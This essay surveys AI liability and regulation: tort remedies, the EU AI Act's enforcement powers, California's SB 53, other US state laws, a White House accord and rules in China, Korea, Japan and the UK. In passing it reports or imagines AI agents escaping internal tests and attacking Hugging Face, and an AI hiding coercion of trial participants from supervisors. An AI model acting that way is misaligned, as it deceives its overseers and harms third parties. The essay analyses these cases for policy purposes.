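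Knowledge is the weak point. Developers usually know more about their models, while governments may know more about who is seeking such weapons. Shavell extends his model to a similar split, in which only the regulator knows about one part of the danger. Firms that underestimate that part take too little care even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, and a rule can correct this. But if the regulator also underestimates the danger, as in the table, the rule will be too weak and lawsuits will not make up for it.

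### Punitive damages for catastrophic risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that lawsuits could help prevent even catastrophes if the law changed. Victims cannot collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so Weil would make developers pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. If that accident could easily have been a catastrophe too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation for the actual injury.

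He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, tricks or pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which divided among the participants would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

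American law would have to change considerably. Weil notes that courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and that they are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation, which here would be multiplied by 200. A summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, adds that there is no precedent for basing such awards on harm that never happened. Weil therefore looks mainly to legislatures, which could announce the change before any accident. He also wants them to impose strict liability and require developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities.

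A jury would struggle to choose the right sum. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the punitive award in the clinical trial case would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators also need to estimate the risk to decide how strict to be, and that a jury will at least have seen how the system failed. This is a fair answer, but a jury would have to set damages directly from its estimate.

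The scheme's reliance on smaller accidents is a more serious weakness. If the clinical trial has only a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system expects to pay only $200 million of a $2 billion punitive award. To give the developer the full incentive, the award would have to be $20 billion, which could bankrupt it and bring back the problem Weil set out to solve. Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if developers expect few of these smaller accidents.

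Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. When a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised a similar worry, Weil proposed that the awards apply only to the extent that the best ways to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

Weil was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). By his account, they see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and they fear that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil argues that governments can subsidise useful AI directly instead of letting developers pass their risks on to others. He adds that rules are good at enforcing known precautions, whereas strict liability rewards developers for inventing better ones. This incentive is an advantage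 because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

Ketan Ramakrishnan has since made a longer case for negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer might release a model that finds flaws in software, which helps some criminals but helps many more people repair their systems. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without counting the benefit of the repairs, while a negligence court could weigh both. To make negligence easier to prove, he would let a jury infer it when a model does something close to a serious crime, and an agent's break-in might well qualify.

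Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence gives companies at risk of insolvency better incentives than strict liability does. The earlier example supports him only for some firms. Under strict liability, a firm with $11 billion would choose moderate care, which costs it $160 million, over high care, which costs $172 million. Under negligence, if high care freed the firm from all liability, it would cost only $150 million and the firm would choose it. The firm with $2 billion would take no care under either system.

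His strongest objection applies to both kinds of liability. A developer that looks for dangers in its model creates evidence that victims could later use against it. The threat of lawsuits may therefore discourage developers from investigating or disclosing risks, which the public depends on them to do. Compulsory insurance might help, since developers would probably have to show insurers that their systems were safe. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate properly, which would require a rule in advance. Even if Weil's scheme worked as intended, such a rule would make it more reliable.

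### When following the rules protects a company

Rules also affect lawsuits. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm, and elsewhere a jury can treat the breach as evidence of negligence. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product was defective if it didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. Skipping a required test of an agent's hacking ability would therefore count heavily against the developer if the agent broke into a bank, but hardly at all if it gave bad medical advice.

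Compliance usually gives a company weaker protection. It can help show reasonable care, but Shavell notes that as a general rule it does not bring immunity. A court may still decide that a careful company would have done more. His model supports this approach, because a low regulatory minimum works only if the threat of lawsuits leads most firms to exceed it.

According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), voluntary standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could also carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common. A developer could therefore not excuse itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless.

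A safe harbour shields a company from some or all liability if it has met set conditions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) make the economic case for one in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Courts make mistakes, so even a careful firm risks losing a lawsuit and may give up a product that would have benefited society. They argue that if a regulator can set suitable standards in advance, compliance should sometimes end liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

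A safe harbour can also make firms more careful. Suppose a firm in the earlier example can pay damages in full and expects to lose 60% of the cases against it under strict liability. It would choose moderate care at $170 million over high care at $174 million. If high care gave it immunity, high care would cost only $150 million, and the firm would switch.

But if the regulator required only moderate care, the safe harbour would give a firm that expected to lose 90% of its cases a reason to do less. Without it, the firm would choose high care, which would cost it $186 million. Under the safe harbour, it could take moderate care for $50 million and owe nothing more. The expected cost to society would rise from $190 million to $250 million, and the victims would get nothing from the firm if an accident happened.

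Full immunity therefore makes most sense where the danger is well understood and a standard closely addresses it, as one might for known drug interactions. Few risks from frontier models meet that condition yet. For the others, a narrower protection could ease the problem Ramakrishnan describes. If a developer promptly reported a danger it had found, the law could stop victims from using the report itself as proof of negligence but still let them sue over the harm.

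## What can the European Union demand of AI developers?

The EU's AI Act mainly sets rules that apply before any harm occurs and leaves compensation for victims to separate liability laws. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A company that sorts job applications with AI therefore faces different duties, and usually a different regulator, from the company that trained the underlying model.

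### Rules for uses and rules for models

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine uses of AI that the Act bans outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, since December 2026, apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems are the next tier. Some work in listed sensitive areas, such as marking exams, choosing job candidates or deciding who gets a loan. Others are safety parts of regulated products, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, but the Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for the sensitive areas and August 2028 for the products.

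National authorities supervise most AI systems. For the bans and transparency rules, which already apply, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two main exceptions: the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model, but a Spanish authority would supervise a recruitment tool that a small Spanish company built on the same model.

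The AI Office is responsible for the models themselves. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some of these requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

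### Models that pose systemic risk

Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

Article 51 of the Act puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capabilities are hard to measure, a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values the model learns) and the number of pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

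The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and it can later ask for a reassessment. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking account of factors such as its abilities and number of users. This matters because computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a developer might find a way to train a very capable model with less of it.

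Providers in this class have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models, and the computers that hold them, against theft and attack. Most of these providers have signed the EU's code of practice, which describes ways to meet these duties. Under the Act, they do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a regulator who disagrees with a developer's risk assessment has to intervene.

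### The powers in force since 2 August 2026

Four articles of the Act let the Commission intervene against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It could do so, for example, if the AI Office suspected that a developer had exaggerated how reliably its model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

The AI Office would probably start by talking to the developer. If that failed, the Commission could use its Article 91 power to demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers supply them.

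If the documents are inadequate, the Office can consult the board of member states' representatives and then test the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also investigate a systemic risk without first showing that the documents were inadequate, particularly if the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts raises an alert.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if necessary. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. In the example, evaluators could remove the model's safety filters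 to find out what it can do without them, and the developer could not watch the test and prepare a flattering explanation.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This should reduce conflicts of interest, but it may shrink the pool of candidates, since many specialists in testing frontier models are paid by the companies that make them.

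Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a model's systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

An evaluation could take months, so the implementing regulation also allows urgent interim measures. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market once it finds initial evidence of a breach. It can do this before opening the formal proceedings that lead to a fine.

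Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure, and does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the documents behind those findings, with business secrets removed, and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

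The percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, where 3% exceeds €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, though the threat is weaker if it expects to escape detection. Losing access to the market could cost much more. If a fifth of this developer's sales were in the EU, a ban on all its models would put €8 billion in annual sales at risk. But a ban would also hurt European businesses that rely on the models, so developers may doubt that the Commission would impose one.

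Under Article 111 of the Act, providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

### How outsiders can report a breach

The AI Office has set up three channels for reporting suspected breaches. Anyone can use its complaint tool to report a provider whose AI system the Office supervises. People who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool, which allows anonymous reports about systems or models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the third channel, which is for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies must identify themselves, explain how they use the model and give enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint.

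The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for frontier models, because employees can see things that never appear in a published safety report. An engineer might know that the company had shortened its tests to meet a launch date. Business customers have reason to complain about missing documentation, but they depend on the developer they would be accusing and cannot complain anonymously through their channel. The implementing regulation does give them a right to comment before the Commission closes a fining case that began with their complaint.

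Victims of an AI agent may not clearly qualify to use any of these channels. If an agent escaped from a developer's internal test and broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital might be neither a customer nor an insider, and the agent might not yet be on the EU market. The hospital could still write to the AI Office, but it could not use the channel for complaints about models.

### The first requests for information

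The Commission first used its new powers in the week of 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed this in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August, which fits Virkkunen's account. Forkast gives 29 August, but the Commission had already discussed the requests publicly by then.

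A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Most of them may not have received detailed questions about safety. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but says only that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security.

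Those developers had to explain how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier informal enquiries.

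These were "simple" requests, the mildest formal step. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and fine the company if it does not answer that one.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier indicated in September that the first requests had gone mainly to firms without an informal dialogue with the AI Office. The Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Regnier still said that "The AI Act is fully enforced" and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

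The Commission later sent both companies requests about their escaped agents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report from October. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). If the answers are still inadequate, Article 92 allows the AI Office to examine the models itself.

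### Who will do the checking

Examining a frontier model takes specialists, and the AI Office has few. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, about one for each company that received a request in August, though only a few of those companies make models that need close study. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen gave the European Parliament slightly higher figures before the new powers took effect. She said the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

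Forkast reports that the Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September. Pour Demain, a think tank, considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. Outside experts and ENISA can do some of the testing, but the Office still needs enough expertise of its own to choose the right tests and defend its conclusions against a developer's lawyers and engineers.

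National authorities are further behind. The Act required each of the 27 member states to name a single contact point for market supervision by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission of one, according to a Parliament briefing cited by 高. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that Ireland, in comments on the Omnibus, asked for further consideration of a German proposal to extend the deadline for setting up national supervisors or to delay legal action against countries that missed it.

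A country without a contact point may still have someone to enforce the Act, and some of the countries that lacked one in March may have acted since. Governments also have until December 2027 to prepare to enforce the high-risk rules, which have been postponed. But eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025, and national authorities are supposed to enforce most of them. If an employer uses a banned emotion-recognition system in a country without a working authority, employees may have no effective way to complain.

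### Too heavy or too weak?

Critics disagree about whether the Act demands too much or too little. Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus did little about this except postpone deadlines. Later deadlines do not make the duties cheaper to meet, and a small company that sells one recruitment tool has fewer people to handle the paperwork than a large competitor.

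The European Commission argues that the rules are needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system turned them down for a job or a public benefit, and existing laws do not fully protect them. It has also accepted part of the complaint that the rules are burdensome. Its Omnibus proposals included dropping a prescribed plan for monitoring products after sale and simplifying registration for some low-risk tasks in sensitive areas. These changes are modest, which supports Raposo's point that the substance of the law has changed little. But nobody can yet measure what the main duties for high-risk systems cost in practice, because they do not apply until December 2027.

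Other critics fear that the EU will not use the law it has. In September 2025, 31 organisations urged the Commission not to delay its implementation, as reported in Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued, as Uuk reports, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

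The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It has good reasons to do so, since engineers may explain a problem more openly in a meeting than in a document their lawyers have checked, and a small office cannot take formal action against every company at once. The powers were also only four months old in December 2026, which is little time to evaluate a frontier model and then hear the developer's defence.

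However, dialogue had worked poorly with the largest companies. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, even through the mandatory summary of training data. Publishing this summary is one of the easiest duties to check, since anyone can see whether a company has done it. If talks did not secure even that, they are unlikely to be enough for duties that only an inspection can verify, such as protecting model weights.

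The criticisms that the Act is too burdensome and that it is weakly enforced could both be right, because they mostly concern different parts of it. The worry about burden is strongest for small companies facing the high-risk rules, while the evidence of weak enforcement mainly concerns large developers of general-purpose models. Cutting small companies' duties would not help the AI Office inspect a frontier model, and the Office could hire more evaluators without adding much to those companies' paperwork. Weak enforcement can also make the burden less fair, because companies that comply bear costs that less careful competitors avoid.

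## How do the United States, China and other countries oversee AI developers?

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws for frontier developers, while the federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements. China checks AI services before they reach the public. South Korea and Japan have passed lighter laws, and the United Kingdom relies on its existing regulators.

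### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the operation count includes later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

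Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers face the heavier duties and the fines. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above the threshold, fail to report an incident and owe no fine under the Act.

Outsiders cannot be sure which models exceed the computing-power threshold, because developers do not have to publish how much they used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS, found only three models above the threshold in a May 2026 list of public estimates: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list probably missed newer models whose developers disclose little.

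A model below the threshold can also be risky. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites DeepSeek's models, which fell outside the law although US government testers found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU can designate such a model individually, but California cannot. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 2027, and every year after, on whether to change the definitions.

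The Act mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. An agent that stole $300 million from a bank would not reach the threshold.

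### A framework that binds its author

Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects. It must describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards the developer then applies, and how the developer reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe the developer's use of recognised standards and outside assessors, its internal governance, its security for unreleased model weights and its response to incidents. The framework must also explain when the developer will update it, and how the developer manages the risks of using its own models internally, such as a model getting around human oversight.

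Many developers had already published such documents voluntarily, but under SB 53 a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. The developer still decides what its framework requires. One company might promise not to release a model until outside testers confirm that it cannot help build a biological weapon. Another might promise only to "consider" the testers' findings, and after doing so it could release the model regardless of them without violating SB 53. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

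Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to this freedom. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law does not protect the public from catastrophic risks because it does not require developers to reduce them. This is slightly too strong, since developers must carry out the safeguards they promise, but the law sets no minimum for those promises.

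When it releases a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It can remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. It must privately send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

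### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with senior officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

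These special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. A safety tester would be covered, but an engineer on the sales team who overheard that managers had cut the tests short might not be. Ordinary California law would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, so the difference in protection is greatest when something looks dangerous but breaks no rule.

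Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.0025% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. A public finding that a company had lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine. But a company that expected to gain $100 million by releasing a model a month early would have little financial reason to keep its promise.

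### The case for "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supplied much of the reasoning behind SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, explains the reasoning behind it. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, people may suffer serious harm first. So the state lets developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check what the developers say, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules later.

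Checking on developers is the weaker part of California's SB 53. The law doesn't give the state a right to test models or require developers to hire auditors. Legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 and then removed it, according to CSIS. The state has to rely on developers' reports, whistleblowers and the ban on false statements, unless the attorney general uses powers from other laws. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and might improve very quickly. An annual review of the law's definitions could be far too slow to keep up.

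Since working on the study, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Their knowledge of both government and industry makes the study's advice more practical, but a state that relies on the same small pool of experts as the companies may find it harder to check those companies independently.

### The law's first year

The Hugging Face hack exposed the limits of SB 53's definitions. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state might have argued that the hack fell into this last category, but it would have had to prove each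 condition.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older sets of state laws in its heading, on unfair competition and public nuisance. These let the state ask a court to order changes at OpenAI, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Even a broader reporting duty would not have helped much at first, because SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident.

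There is little evidence on how well developers follow SB 53. The study by Stelling and colleagues, in which the frameworks scored poorly, was done before the law took effect and used much stricter criteria than the law does. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial tests for dangers such as bioterrorism and cyberterrorism. A company could score poorly on either measure and still comply with SB 53, which requires it to describe its approach.

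In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require those safeguards for that model. A vague framework makes such disputes hard to settle. Incident reports would help outsiders judge, but they are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

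### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, and Illinois's SB 315 follow the basic design of California's SB 53. Both apply from the beginning of 2027. CSIS reports that the final version of RAISE uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and that the Illinois law also places duties on outside evaluators of models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
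|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside assessment | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

New York's fines are a little heavier, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. RAISE also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has opened registration for these developers. A dedicated office could build expertise that an emergency agency with many other duties may not develop. But New York dropped whistleblower protection from its bill, so the office may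 hear less from people inside the companies.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York legislators had also proposed outside evaluations, but removed them after fierce opposition. A developer that sells its model in Illinois, New York and California will probably have to prepare for the Illinois audit, so New Yorkers and Californians may benefit from a check that their own laws do not require, though they will benefit less if the results stay confidential.

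In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing safeguards into a statute, but a weaker one against giving a state the power to inspect, because inspectors can change their tests as models change.

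Industry was divided over California's bill. The California Assembly's analysis lists Anthropic among its supporters and several technology associations among those who opposed it or wanted amendments. The Trump administration prefers a single light national law that would override state rules, but Congress has not passed one.

### The White House accord

Anthropic's Mythos model briefly pushed the administration towards stricter oversight. The company restricted the model's release in April 2026 after the model found thousands of software flaws by itself. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, then said the White House was considering an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the executive order of 2 June instead set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. Three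 months later, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the scheme. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the government was reviewing frontier systems under a framework the public could not see.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed an accord with President Trump on internal safety controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

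The accord included no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December after meeting the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
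| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the safeguards, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract on December 31, because the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The accord isn't legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so missing a date carries no penalty. Its deadlines still make broken promises easier to notice than the vague commitments of 2023 did. A company that falsely told the public it had hired an auditor might also face a deception claim like California's.

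### The federal testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main civilian tester of frontier models. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, with an emphasis on national security.

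CAISI needs these companies' consent to test their models and cannot stop a release. It doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, but once those models are public, nobody can recall every copy.

Other parts of the federal government have stronger powers. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls can keep a model from foreigners, but they were not designed to check whether the developer has made it safe. A company that refuses a CAISI test might still worry about what else the government could do, so cooperation is less voluntary than it formally appears.

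### China's checks before release

China regulates AI through several narrower rules instead of one general law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice the filing works much like a licence, because officials can ask for changes before they accept it.

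A 2024 technical document, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, sets out what a company should test. For example, the company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of them. A model that passes the first test by refusing almost everything would fail the second.

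These tests are more precise than anything in SB 53, but they cover different risks. The document's list of 31 risks begins with breaches of "core socialist values" and includes discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. Much of the list concerns what a chatbot says, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. A separate government-backed framework, updated in 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but companies do not have to follow it.

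Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Services must add visible or audible labels in many cases and put hidden labels in the file's data, using a format set by a mandatory national standard. Platforms must check files for hidden labels and warn users when they find one. These rules address fraud and confusion more than catastrophic risk.

### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

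South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The implementing rules use 10²⁶ operations as one test of which models qualify, the same figure California uses. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

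South Korea's science ministry can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to correct or stop a violation. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), even for ignoring such an order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so in December 2026 the law was in force but companies did not yet face fines.

Japan's AI promotion law, fully in force since September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give companies advice and guidance. The law contains no fines. For measures stronger than guidance, Japan relies on reputational pressure and existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

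The United Kingdom asks its existing regulators to apply common principles to AI in their own fields. For instance, the data protection regulator handles misuse of personal information, and the medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating the social network X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others without consent. Ofcom could act because the Online Safety Act already covered such images on social networks. A developer whose model escaped from an internal test would not fall as clearly within any one regulator's field.

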